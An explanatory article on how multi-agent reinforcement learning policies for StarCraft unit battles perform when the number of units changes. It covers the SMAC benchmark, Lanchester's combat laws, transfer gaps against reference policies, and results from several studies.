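# How policies learned by teams of agents fail when the team size changes slightly

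## StarCraft II unit battles and how a change in team size is tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent towards actions that lead to higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at the same time. Agents that form a team, such as robots in a formation, usually share one reward, so they succeed or fail together.

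Researchers mostly train a team of agents with a fixed number of members, but in use the numbers can change, for example when a robot breaks down or the other side has one more unit. A policy that works for five agents may not work for six, and this is hard to test because changing the team size usually changes the task too.

### Teams that learn

The standard mathematical model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each time step t, each of n agents partially observes the state of the world and chooses an action, and the whole team receives one reward r_t. Training looks for policies that maximise the expected value of r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. Because n is part of the model's definition, a team with one more member is, strictly speaking, a new problem, and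 the model does not guarantee that a good solution to the old problem will work for the new one.

Much of the field relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, in a simulator or a laboratory, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and the full state of the world. Afterwards, each agent has to act on only its own history of observations and actions.

The agents on a team also tend to share the same neural network weights. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, did this to speed up learning, and added an identification number to each agent's observations so that the copies could still behave differently. Sharing weights makes it easy to add agents by copying the network again, but the copy only runs if the sizes of its inputs and outputs still fit.

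### A SMAC battle

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a benchmark of 14 small battles in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Samvelyan and colleagues kept the full game's combat and left out gathering resources and constructing buildings. Each agent controls one unit. The opponent is the game's built-in AI, a script that does not learn. It orders its units to attack at the start of each battle, and SMAC runs it at the "very difficult" level.

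Each agent observes only a circle of radius 9 around its unit. For every living unit inside that circle, the observation contains the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. Dead teammates and teammates outside the circle are both missing from the observation, so an agent cannot always tell how large its team is. The shooting range is 6, so a unit must move closer to fire on an enemy it sees beyond that range. An agent can move in four directions, stop, attack a specific enemy or, if its unit is dead, take a "no-op" action. Against six Marines, the game's basic riflemen, that makes twelve actions. Samvelyan and colleagues also switched off StarCraft units' normal automatic return fire, so an allied unit with a poor policy will do nothing when under fire.

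A battle ends when one side is dead or time runs out, which counts as a defeat. The score is the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy in time. Training normally also rewards damage and kills, but neither counts toward the score. To win consistently, a team typically needs to focus fire, with several units shooting the same enemy so that it dies sooner, and to avoid overkill, which is firing more shots at an enemy than are needed to kill it.

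Map names list the units. The map 3s5z is symmetric because each side has 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots. On asymmetric maps, the enemy has more units. For example, 5m_vs_6m sets 5 Marines against 6, and 10m_vs_11m sets 10 against 11. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) still includes both of these asymmetric maps among its tests, in a re-implementation of SMAC that runs without the game engine.

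Researchers can test a change in team size by taking a policy trained at, for example, 5 against 5 and running it at 5 against 6 with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. Training and evaluating a policy on an asymmetric map such as 5m_vs_6m does not test such a change, because the policy has faced six enemies since its first battle.

A policy can also score well on its training map without observing the battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the time step and the agent's identification number. Such policies can only play back a schedule of actions, but on 3s5z and several other maps they did as well as policies with full observations. They failed to learn on four maps, including 5m_vs_6m. These policies have no information about how many units are on the field, so there is little reason to expect them to adjust when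 that number changes.

SMACv2, the benchmark Ellis and colleagues built in response, randomises the unit types and starting positions in every battle. The probabilities of the unit types are the same in training and testing, and the number of units on each side is fixed within a scenario (for example, 5 against 5 or 10 against 11), so a good score doesn't show whether a policy would work with a different number of units.

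### Four changes in the numbers

"Changing the team size" can refer to at least four different things, and they do not have the same effect on a battle.

When a team trained on battles of 5 Marines against 5 faces an extra enemy, the battle becomes 5 against 6. The team stays the same size, but this changes the unit-count asymmetry, the difference between the numbers of units on the two sides. The battle is harder, and every agent has one more target to choose from.

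An extra teammate makes the battle 6 against 5, which is easier, so the score can mislead in the opposite direction. The win rate may rise just because the team has more firepower, even if the sixth Marine gets in the way or shoots at the wrong target. A higher win rate therefore doesn't prove that the policy copes with the larger team, since a policy trained for six might have won even more often.

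Both sides can also grow together, from 5 against 5 to 10 against 10. This roughly keeps the balance of strength but changes coordination, because ten Marines that all fire at one target waste more shots than five do. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) includes a similar test. The configurations are 5 against 5, 7 against 7 and 10 against 11, and at test time the number of allies is drawn at random between 3 and 12, with the number of enemies adjusted accordingly.

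The remaining case is the loss of a teammate during the episode. Units also die in ordinary battles, so a trained policy has plenty of experience fighting on with fewer units. But in those battles, the enemy has usually taken damage by the time a Marine dies. If a Marine breaks down in the first seconds, the smaller team faces an undamaged enemy, a situation the policy may hardly ever have met in training.

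A broken unit can also harm its team by staying on the field. In the StarCraft II experiments of *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022), a crashed agent takes random actions, and in one battle this caused a healthy teammate to stop acting sensibly too. In another battle, a team of Stalkers could win by simply attacking as long as enough of them worked, but lost if it kept doing so after a crash. According to the paper, an algorithm that has found an easy way to win has little incentive to learn a more robust one.

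### Harder battle or worse play

The obvious measure of the damage is the score in the old battle minus the score in the new one. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this difference the generalisation gap and warns against relying on it alone. A policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. If the scores in the two settings are not comparable, the size of the gap may be meaningless.

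Win rates in two different battles are often not comparable in this sense. The original SMAC maps 3s5z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z have unit lists that differ by a single enemy Zealot. Samvelyan and colleagues trained teams separately on each map with QMIX, a widely used method that learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team. The teams won 97% of their battles on the first map and 2% on the second, even though each was tested on the map it had trained on. If someone had moved the 3s5z team to the harder map and it had lost, the drop in win rate alone could not have shown whether the policy was brittle or the battle was too hard for QMIX to learn.

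The test requires a reference policy, which is trained at the test's team size and shows what score is attainable there. The transfer gap is the reference policy's score minus the transferred policy's score in the same battle.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a policy trained at 5 against 5 wins 95% of those battles, and wins 30% when the enemy brings a sixth Marine. Suppose also that a reference policy, trained at 5 against 6, wins 75% there. The transferred policy has fallen by 65 points, and the fall splits into two parts:

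95 − 30 = (95 − 75) + (75 − 30) = 20 + 45

Of the 65-point fall, 20 points are due to the harder battle, since even a team trained against six enemies has a win rate that much lower. The other 45 are the transfer gap. If the reference policy had won only 32% of its battles, the same fall would have included a transfer gap of only 2 points, which would be little reason to call the policy brittle.

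Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction in theory in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. One group of theorems bounds how much the best attainable value can change when a team gains, loses or swaps a member. Another theorem bounds how far the old team's optimal policy can fall short of the new team's optimum. For two teams of equal size with different members, the second bound is exactly twice the first.

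The theoretical limits are of little help with Marines. The theorems describe each agent by a vector of capabilities and a weight for its influence. They assume that rewards and the way the environment changes depend linearly on the capabilities, with weights that always sum to one. When an agent leaves, the limit on the change in value is proportional to the difference between its capabilities and the weighted average of the others'. For identical units that difference is zero, which would mean that a team of five Marines loses nothing by becoming a team of four. That is plainly wrong in a firefight, because weights that sum to one can't represent the advantage of having more units. The theory therefore still supports the distinction, but it can't be used to calculate the change in value.

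The transfer gap is only as reliable as the reference policy, whose performance is a lower bound on what is attainable. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the reference scored 2%, so no transferred policy could have had a gap of more than 2 points, however badly it played. By 2022, Ellis and colleagues described newer methods as performing strongly on all SMAC maps, so the battle was winnable and the early reference was weak.

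Takahagi, Motokawa and Sugawara (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes*. Their agents collect objects on a grid, earning a point for each object and losing a point for each collision. The researchers trained a team of four, copied one of its policies to every member of teams of three, four and five, and compared these teams with teams trained at each size.

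| Agents | Training episodes of the reference | Reward, reference team | Reward, copied policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 103.1 | 116.1 | +12.6% |
| 4 | 30,000 | 141.5 | 131.5 | −7.1% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 145.6 | 140.3 | −3.6% |

With three agents, the transferred policy beat the reference. Both teams collected practically the same number of objects, and Takahagi and colleagues suggest that the copied policy had become better at avoiding collisions after 30,000 episodes of training, compared with the reference's 10,000. The four-agent row is a useful control because the team size did not change, yet the score still dropped by 7.1% when four copies of one policy replaced four different policies. Without that row, a reader might attribute the 3.6% drop at five agents to the extra member.

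In the same experiments, Takahagi and colleagues also continued training the copied policy at the new team size, which gives a stronger reference. With further training, the team of three reached a reward of 133.3 and the team of five peaked at 161.4. The policy without further training falls about 13% short of these scores at both sizes, whereas the table shows a gain at three agents and a small loss at five. The 13% is probably a little too high, because the further training began from the best of the four source policies and the table averages over all of them. Even so, compared with the longer-trained reference, the apparent success at three agents becomes a moderate transfer gap.

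When nobody has trained a reference policy, a better-performing method can partly serve as the comparison. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disabled one or two randomly chosen units in trained SMAC teams and left the enemy unchanged. Most training methods lost much of their win rate. Some or all of that loss could come from being outnumbered, since a team of eight Marines with one disabled fights 7 against 8. But the method that Lee and colleagues propose, which disturbs the agents' observations and actions during training, still won 88% of these battles. This shows that a high win rate was possible, so if another method's win rate collapses in the same battle, the missing Marine can't fully explain it.

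Chance also affects measured win rates. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend 32 battles per test, repeated over five independent training runs. If a policy's true win rate is 50%, a single test of 32 battles has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 12. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain a transfer gap of 45 points, but a gap of 10 points from one test of each policy could easily be noise.

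## How much one extra enemy changes a battle of five Marines

A team can lose on the SMAC map 5m_vs_6m because it plays poorly or because it faces an extra enemy. A combat model from 1916 gives a first estimate of the advantage the enemy gets from its sixth Marine. The win rates of teams trained on the map show how much of that advantage good play can overcome.

### Lanchester's square law

The model comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who was writing about air warfare. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose R red units fight G green units. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The numbers then change at the rates

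dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If the constant is positive, red can't run out of units, because the left-hand side would be zero or negative at R = 0. So red wins whenever rR² is greater than gG² at the start. A side's strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because an extra unit adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more unit to destroy.

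For five red Marines to be an even match for six green ones, r × 25 must equal g × 36, so each red Marine must be 36/25 = 1.44 times as effective. The Marines are identical, so the extra 44% has to come from better control. Some of it can come from reducing the enemy's killing rate. For example, a team that kills 1.2 times as fast and cuts the enemy's killing rate by a factor of 1.2 is 1.44 times as effective, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

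If both sides are equally effective, the six win and √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3 of them survive. They started with one Marine more and finish with more than half their force. The same arithmetic for larger battles gives:

| Battle | Advantage the smaller side needs | Survivors of the larger side if units are equally effective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 6 | 1.44 | 3.3 of 6 (55%) |
| 8 against 9 | 1.27 | 4.1 of 9 (46%) |
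| 10 against 11 | 1.21 | 4.6 of 11 (42%) |
| 15 against 16 | 1.14 | 5.6 of 16 (35%) |

A team of n units facing n + 1 needs an advantage of (1 + 1/n)², or roughly 1 + 2/n. One extra enemy is therefore a large change for a team of five but a modest one for a team of fifteen.

Early losses also matter more in small teams. If the five Marines kill an enemy before losing anyone, the battle becomes 5 against 5. If they lose a Marine first, they are at 4 against 6 and need an advantage of 2.25. A team that starts at 10 against 11 and loses the first unit needs only 1.49. (These figures ignore any damage the survivors have already taken.)

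### Where the law breaks down in StarCraft

The equations assume that every living unit can always fire at an enemy and never wastes a shot. Marines in SMAC have a limited shooting range, so a Marine at the back of a group may have no enemy in range. This limit can hurt either side, and a smaller team can exploit it.

MacKay calculates what happens when an army has to fight in two halves, and the same calculation applies to Marines. If five Marines could fight three of the six enemies first and the other three afterwards, √(25 − 9) = 4 of the five would survive the first fight and √(16 − 9) ≈ 2.6 would survive the second. The smaller side would win without shooting any better than the enemy.

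Trained teams do something similar. In *UNMAS*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2022) trained teams with a method whose networks adjust as units die. In replays of the battles, the Marines shifted their formation so that several of them attacked a few enemies at a time.

The law also treats a unit as either alive or dead. A wounded Marine does as much damage as a healthy one, so it is valuable to keep wounded Marines alive. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, give the example of one healthy Marine against two Marines at half health. Both sides have the same total health, but the pair does damage twice as fast and wins with one Marine left. In the replays that Chai and colleagues studied, Marines with low health stepped back while healthier teammates moved forward to take the fire. The enemy still has to deal as much damage to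 kill the whole team, but more Marines keep shooting for longer.

Overkill pulls the real killing rate below the model's, by an amount that depends on how many units fire together.

Lanchester's linear law covers units that fight hand to hand, such as Zealots, when each can fight only one opponent at a time and the surplus units on the larger side have to wait their turn. A side's strength then grows with its number of units instead of the square of that number. Five units would each have to be only 1.2 times as effective as their opponents to match six. If all the units were equally effective, the six would win with one survivor.

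### How well the law predicts StarCraft battles

Stanescu and colleagues replaced the square with an adjustable exponent to cover cases between the two laws. In their experiments with the original StarCraft, an exponent of about 1.56 worked best on average. With that exponent, five units need an advantage of 1.33 to match six, and if all units are equally effective, the six would win with about 2.5 survivors. The average includes hand-to-hand units, so battles between Marines alone may be closer to the square law.

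To test the model, Stanescu and colleagues generated battles in SparCraft, a StarCraft combat simulator. The armies mixed seven unit types, and both sides followed the same simple script. The researchers fitted each unit type's strength on 10 to 500 battles, then predicted the winners of 500 others. The model was right 89.8% of the time after 10 training battles and 93.2% after 500.

Human players are a harder test because they don't follow a script. For *Combat Models for RTS Games*, Uriarte and Ontañón (2016) extracted battles from 600 replays of professional games. They kept the 6,066 in which both armies fought and one was destroyed, with an average of 9.4 units per battle. Their version of the square law calculates each army's effectiveness from the average damage rate and health of its units. It predicted the winner correctly in 94.1% of the battles, using only the starting armies.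 On the 4,558 battles that SparCraft could also simulate, the square law was right 94.5% of the time and the simulator 85% to 88%, depending on the script. Uriarte and Ontañón suspect that the simulator did worse because its scripts control units differently than human players do.

These accuracies are weaker evidence about 5 against 6 than they appear. On the same 6,066 battles, a formula that multiplies each unit's health by its damage rate and adds up the results was right 90.4% of the time. Its total grows linearly with the number of identical units. A linear rule and a square rule were both right in at least nine battles in ten, so most of the battles were probably not close, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well either rule predicts close ones. A battle between five and six identical Marines is close enough that how the units are controlled can decide it.

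The law accounts for control through the effectiveness values r and g, but it can't predict those values, which depend partly on who commands the units and who they are fighting. Stanescu and colleagues note that a player who handles Marines better should get a higher value for Marines. They also ran tournaments in which a StarCraft program used the model to decide when to attack and when to retreat. The program won 63.9% of its games on average against six opponents with standard unit strengths, and 69.7% with strengths fitted to past battles against each opponent.

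For 5m_vs_6m, the law predicts that a team will lose if it controls its Marines no better than the built-in AI does. A team needs an advantage of around 1.44, or 1.33 with the fitted exponent, to win about half its battles, and one well above that to win nearly all of them.

### What teams trained on the map achieve

Chai and colleagues' older results give the cleanest comparison because they trained several methods on even and uneven Marine maps under the same conditions. They had no 5 against 5 map, but they used 3 against 3 and 8 against 8. After 2 million time steps of training, all six methods that they ran themselves won between 97% and 99% of the battles on both even maps. On 5m_vs_6m, the same methods won between 55% and 82%. QMIX, for example, won 98% at 8 against 8 and 72% on 5m_vs_6m. Chai and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven battle leaving less room for mistakes.

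By 2026, most of that drop had disappeared for the stronger methods. *MAGIC* (2026) compares six methods on 5m_vs_6m, with five training runs each. One is MAPPO, a multi-agent version of a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The paper's proposed method adds a bonus to MAPPO's reward when an agent's action affects its teammates several steps later.

| Results from | Method | Even map | Win rate on even map | Win rate on 5m_vs_6m |
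|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues | QMIX | 8 Marines against 8 | 98% | 72% |
| Chai and colleagues | UNMAS | 8 Marines against 8 | 97% | 82% |
| *MAGIC* | QMIX | 3s5z | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| *MAGIC* | MAPPO | 3s5z | 94.1% | 90.5% |
| *MAGIC* | MAGIC | 3s5z | 97.8% | 95.6% |

The even map in the lower three rows has Stalkers and Zealots, which are harder to coordinate than Marines, so the small differences in those rows probably understate the disadvantage of facing a sixth Marine. Five Marines can still beat six in more than 90% of battles. A reference policy that wins only 72% is weak by current standards.

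Win rates also depend on the training settings. The bonus in *MAGIC* relies on a learned model that predicts how the battle will continue. Adding heavy noise to that model lowered the win rate on 5m_vs_6m from 95.6% to 82.4%, even though the battle and the basic algorithm stayed the same.

Teams do much worse when they learn only from recordings of earlier battles. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) reports that OMIGA, which learns this way, won 49% of battles on 5m_vs_6m after learning from expert play and 19% after learning from medium-quality play. With medium-quality recordings of 3 Marines against 3, it won 33%. Low scores on 5m_vs_6m can therefore reflect poor training data as well as the extra enemy.

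On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the map with one extra enemy Zealot, the reference win rate has risen even further from QMIX's original 2%. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports win rates between 78.2% and 98.4% for four methods that draw on a memory of past episodes. Results still vary a lot between training runs. *GRASP* (2026) reports an average of 62% for MAPPO and 78% for its own method, each over three runs, with standard deviations of about 35 percentage points. A single run could therefore make the battle look much harder or easier than it is.

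This map also shows that the effect of an extra unit depends on its role as well as on the ratio of numbers. By the square law, 8 against 9 should be easier than 5 against 6, yet Chai and colleagues call 3s5z_vs_3s6z the most difficult of their six maps. The extra Zealot helps the enemy block the team's Zealots and reach its Stalkers, which deal much of the damage from a distance.

Scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable, even on a map with the same name. QMIX's 72% in 2022 and 78.5% in 2026 come from different code and possibly different lengths of training. Researchers also use different versions of StarCraft II, which can change the scores.

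The gap is wider for SMAX, the engine-free version of SMAC used in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*. That paper reports rewards on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a fixed reference score, so a result of 0.9 does not mean that the team won 90% of its battles. For a transfer test to be fair, the reference policy has to come from the same simulator and game version as the policy under test.

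With current methods, adding a sixth enemy Marine lowers the win rate by perhaps 5 to 10 percentage points for a team that has trained against six enemies, assuming five Marines would win close to 100% of battles against five.

By the square law, a team that has trained only on even battles could lose far more than that, even if the sixth enemy doesn't confuse the policy. Suppose a team trained at 5 against 5 is 1.2 times as effective as the built-in AI. It wins the even battle with about two Marines left, and once it wins reliably, training does little to improve it further. Against six, its strength of 1.2 × 25 = 30 falls short of the enemy's 36, and it loses with more than two enemies still standing. The team plays as well as before, but to beat six enemies it would have to be more than 1.44 times as effective as the built-in AI, which its training never required.

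## Policies trained on fifteen Marines against sixteen

In *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies* (2016), Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues trained policies on battles of 15 Marines against 16 in StarCraft: Brood War, an expansion of the original StarCraft. The opponent was the game's built-in AI. The researchers then ran the policies, with no further training, on battles with other numbers of units. They warned that policies "can learn strategies that overfit a given number of units".

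### One command after another

Usunier and colleagues used a single policy that takes in the full game state and controls the whole army, rather than separate agents as in SMAC. At the start of a battle against 16 enemies, each of the 15 Marines can move in eight directions or attack any enemy, which gives it 24 possible commands. The army therefore has 24¹⁵, or about 5 × 10²⁰, possible combinations of commands, far too many to compare.

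The policy therefore commands the Marines one after another, in random order. For each Marine, it scores every available command and picks the one with the highest score. The score can depend on the commands already given to other Marines that round, so if seven Marines have been told to shoot one enemy, the policy can send the eighth to another. All the commands then take effect together, and a new round starts nine frames (a little over a third of a second) later.

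The network takes 17 numbers for each living unit on either side, including the unit's health and several distances. One of these is the distance between the unit's target and the target under consideration, which is zero if the two are the same. The same small network processes every unit's numbers, and the policy then takes the average and the maximum of the results over all units, which always gives 200 numbers, however many units are alive. An extra Marine therefore requires no change to the network, and a failure at a new count can't come from a lack of inputs.

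Usunier and colleagues trained this network with three algorithms, using damage-based rewards scaled by the number of units. Two were standard. Deep Q-learning (DQN) estimates the value of each command, and a policy-gradient method makes commands more likely if they led to high rewards. The third, their own zero-order method, changes some of the network's weights at random before a battle and keeps the change until the end, so the army tries one consistent strategy instead of being disrupted by random commands.

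### Win rates at other unit counts

The comparison included five scripts. One attacks the closest enemy, another attacks the weakest, and a third gives no orders and leaves the units to the built-in AI. The tests also covered Wraiths, flying units that can overlap, whereas Marines get in each other's way. Each win rate below comes from 1,000 battles.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best script | DQN | Policy gradient | Zero-order |
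|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Marines against 16 | 15 against 16 (training map) | 81% (closest / no orders) | 13% | 19% | 79% |
| | 5 against 5 | 96% (weakest / closest) | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| | 15 against 15 | 97% (closest) | 27% | 16% | 80% |
| | 18 against 18 | 98% (closest / no orders) | 18% | 25% | 82% |
| | 18 against 20 | 63% (no orders) | 0% | 1% | 17% |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 15 against 17 (training map) | 20% (closest) | 16% | 14% | 49% |
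| | 5 against 5 | 78% (closest) | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| | 15 against 13 | 100% (random / closest) | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| | 15 against 15 | 95% (closest) | 87% | 61% | 99% |
| | 18 against 18 | 99% (closest) | 92% | 56% | 100% |
| | 18 against 20 | 71% (closest) | 31% | 24% | 76% |

The smallest change removes one enemy, from 15 Marines against 16 to 15 against 15. This makes the battle easier, but the zero-order policy's win rate rose only from 79% to 80%. The script that attacks the closest enemy did about as well as the policy on the training map, winning 81% of battles, and it gained 16 points to reach 97% once the extra enemy was gone. Each test had 1,000 battles, so chance can explain only a few points of the difference between the two gains.

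There is no reference policy for 15 against 15, but the script shows that a 97% win rate was attainable, and the policy fell 17 points short of that. It's less clear that the change in numbers caused the shortfall. The policy may have had weaknesses that lost it one battle in five regardless of the enemy's numbers. In replays, for example, its Marines sometimes split their fire when only a few were left. A policy trained by the same method at 15 against 15 might also have won only 80% of its battles.

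The fall at 18 against 20 is harder to attribute to such weaknesses. The best script's win rate there was 18 points lower than on the training map, while the zero-order policy's was 62 points lower. However, that script gives no orders and leaves its units to the built-in AI, which the learned policies had no command to do, so its 63% win rate may overstate what they could have reached. Still, according to Usunier and colleagues, a human expert can win all of these battles every time.

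Only the 5 against 5 test has a proper baseline, because Usunier and colleagues also trained policies on that map. The policies trained there won 99% of battles with DQN, 92% with policy gradient and 100% with the zero-order method, and the transferred policies fell short of them by 3, 13 and 20 points. The DQN policy trained at 15 against 16 lost 87% of its battles on that map but won 96% at 5 against 5. It had learned to focus fire, which made 15 Marines bump into each other on the way to a single target. The script that attacks the weakest enemy did almost the same, winning 10% at 15 against 16 and 96% at 5 against 5. Overfitting can't explain the script's results, because it was never trained, so some rules work well for five Marines and badly for fifteen.

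On the Wraith maps, the zero-order policy transferred well. It matched or beat the best script everywhere except at 5 against 5, where it was 4 points behind. The network and the algorithm were the same as for Marines, so neither can fully explain why the Marine policy had trouble transferring. The obvious difference is that Marines, unlike Wraiths, collide with each other, and the right way to move through a crowd depends on how many units are in it.

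The low training scores are now mostly of historical interest because current methods score higher on SMAC's uneven maps. The zero-order results are more useful because the policy behind them could already win on the Marine map it was trained on.

### Seven shots to kill a Marine

A small change in numbers could also have an abrupt effect on shooting. A Marine in Brood War has 40 hit points and a shot removes 6, so six shots leave it with 4 and the seventh kills it. If several Marines fire at one enemy at the same moment, the number of volleys they need changes in steps:

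| Marines firing at one enemy | Volleys needed | Shots fired | Shots wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Adding a seventh Marine to a group of six doubles its killing rate, although adding one or two Marines to a group of four has no effect. Lanchester's law doesn't capture these jumps because it assumes that firepower changes smoothly.

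Suppose seven shots kill an enemy, and a policy has learned to split 14 Marines into two groups of seven, each with its own target. The army kills two enemies per volley and wastes no shots. If one Marine is missing and the policy still splits the army this way, the group of seven kills one enemy per volley, but the group of six needs two volleys per enemy. Losing 7% of the Marines therefore cuts the army's killing rate by 25%, from 2 enemies per volley to 1.5. A more flexible policy would lose only 7% of its killing rate, by having one Marine finish off the wounded enemy while the other five start on the next. Under the fixed split, a fifteenth Marine would add nothing, because whichever group it joined would waste one shot per volley.

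This mechanism is possible, but none of the studies discussed here tested it by adding or removing one shooter and counting the wasted shots. Usunier and colleagues did see overkill in their replays. A Wraith dies after six hits, and the policy-gradient policy sent all 15 Wraiths at one target, which wasted nine shots. The zero-order policy had learned to spread its fire but still often put more than six Wraiths on a target. Usunier and colleagues suggest that the surplus may have been a safeguard in case a unit was lost.

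The network's averaging may make exact counts hard to learn, because an average reflects the share of units aiming at an enemy more directly than the number. Seven shooters are 23% of the 31 units in a battle of 15 against 16. The same share would be about eight shooters in a battle of 18 against 18 and about two in a battle of 5 against 5.

There are also reasons to doubt that fixed groups explain much. In most battles, a team of 15 Marines shrinks to 14, 13 and then 12 as units die, so a habit that works only for 14 would reduce reward during training. A missing shooter also can't explain the disappointing result at 15 against 15, where the policy had as many Marines as in training. And Marines come into range at different times, so they don't all fire at once.

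The closest thing to a test is a later study that shares two authors with the 2016 one, *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained a network to score every pairing of a unit with an enemy, and the game's attack command handled the moving and shooting. In one version, each unit attacks its highest-scoring target. A second version limits the damage assigned to each enemy according to its remaining health, so units look for another target once enough are firing at the first.

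After training at 10 Marines against 10, the version with the damage limit won 94% of those battles and the version without it won 82%. The limit's advantage was 6 percentage points at 5 against 5, 12 at 10 against 10, 15 at 15 against 15 and 38 at 30 against 30. This fits the idea that uncoordinated fire is a bigger handicap for larger armies. The results don't show a jump between 13 and 14 shooters, because no test compared neighbouring numbers.

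Avoiding overkill can also lower the win rate. Carion and colleagues also ran a script that keeps reassigning units so that no shots are wasted. With 10 Marines against 10, it won practically no battles, while the script that simply attacks the weakest enemy won 44%. Wraiths can change targets without running into each other, and with 15 of them against 17, the reassigning script won 58% and the simpler one practically none.

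### One extra enemy against a targeting policy

The same experiments directly test the effect of adding one Marine to the enemy's side. All results below for the learned policy are medians over ten training runs of the version with the damage limit, which was trained only at 10 against 10.

| Marines | Closest-enemy script | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 77% | 90% |
| 10 against 10 (training map) | 77% | 94% |
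| 10 against 11 | 25% | 52% |
| 15 against 15 | 75% | 92% |
| 15 against 16 | 40% | 68% |
| 30 against 30 | 69% | 74% |

At 10 Marines, the extra enemy lowered the learned policy's win rate by 42 points and the script's by 52. The script isn't trained, so its drop can't be a failure of learning. With 15 Marines the drops were smaller, 24 and 35 points, as one would expect from Lanchester's law. Carion and colleagues didn't train a reference policy on 10 against 11, and such a policy might well have won more than 52% of its battles. Still, the learned policy's win rate fell less than the script's, so these results give little sign that the policy is brittle.

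A mixed army separates the effect of team size from the effect of being outnumbered even more clearly. Carion and colleagues used the same method to train a policy controlling 10 Zerglings, which fight hand to hand, and 10 Hydralisks, which shoot, against an identical army. The policy won 90% of these battles. When both sides received one more unit of each type, it won 87%. When only the enemy did, it won 46%. The win rate fell only slightly when both teams grew equally, so most of the drop came from being outnumbered.

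The 2019 policy outperformed the scripts at every Marine count, whereas the learned Marine policies from 2016 never beat the best script at an unfamiliar size. But the win rates can't be compared across the two studies. The script that attacks the closest enemy won 81% of battles at 15 against 16 in the 2016 study and 40% in the 2019 study. Carion and colleagues explain that starting positions, and how often the enemy receives a new order to attack, strongly affect the results.

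### Much larger battles

Carion and colleagues say their approach beats strong scripts with five times more units than in training. This claim is about Wraiths and a third version of the method, which also learns when several units should concentrate on the same target. This version trained at 15 against 17, where it won 89% of battles. With the same ratio between the sides, it won 99% at 30 against 34 and 52% at 60 against 68. The best script won 81%, 90% and 1% on these three maps.

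The largest battle, 80 against 82, is almost even, so by the ratio of numbers it should have been easier than the training battle. The policy won 36% and the best script won 32%. The results show that the learned targeting holds up better than fixed rules. But no reference policy exists for any of the larger maps, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the policy and how much from the difficulty of commanding 80 Wraiths.

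Kelly and Churchill (2020), in *Transfer Learning Between RTS Combat Scenarios Using Component-Action Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provide the missing reference results for StarCraft II. They trained policies with 4, 8, 16 and 32 Marines on each side and tested each at all four sizes, always with equal teams. Their network takes the battlefield as an image, so its input has the same size for any number of units. The scores below were measured after 300,000 training steps and count a draw as half a win.

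| Tested on | Trained on 4 | Trained on 8 | Trained on 16 | Trained on 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 69% | 66% | 62% | 63% |
| 8 against 8 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 54% |
| 16 against 16 | 59% | 55% | 70% | 45% |
| 32 against 32 | 33% | 28% | 44% | 33% |

The policy trained on 4 Marines has no transfer gap at 8 Marines and a gap of about 10 points at 16. At 32, it and the reference both scored 33%, which would mean no gap, but the reference was weak. The policy trained on 16 Marines scored 44% in the same battle, and one trained on 32 for twice as long scored 47%. Measured against the 47% score, the gap is about 14 points.

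Longer training often lowered scores. After 600,000 steps, the policy trained on 16 Marines scored 30% on the 16-Marine map, while the policy trained on 4 scored 64% on the same map. Kelly and Churchill kept the best of three training runs for each setting, and they acknowledge that the variation between runs may be too large to reveal a trend. The finding that scores fall as the difference in size grows seems plausible, but the table doesn't test it for small changes, since the smallest is from four Marines to eight.

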